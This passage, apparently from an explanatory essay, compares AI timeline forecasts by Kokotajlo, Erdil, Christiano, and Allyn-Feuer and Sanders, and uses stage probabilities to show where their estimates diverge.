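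Kokotajlo's case has two main stages. First AI fully automates AI research, and then progress accelerates a lot. He thought the first stage was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. If both men gave it an 80% chance by 2029, Kokotajlo would need at least 63% for the second stage, while Erdil's overall forecast of 20% would imply 25%. Neither man gave these stage figures, but the example shows how a disagreement about one stage could produce the whole gap between their forecasts.

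Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, was closer to Kokotajlo. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. His forecast and those of the AI Futures Project assume that nobody slows AI down. They leave out the regulation step, to which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave 70%, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

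Erdil is the sceptic in this debate, but his timelines have shortened considerably. In April 2025, he told Patel that AGI was about three decades away. By November 2026, his median date for full automation was 2040. A median of 2040 means a 50% chance by then, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave 0.4% for their 2043 deadline, although full automation needn't meet their cost limit of $25 an hour.
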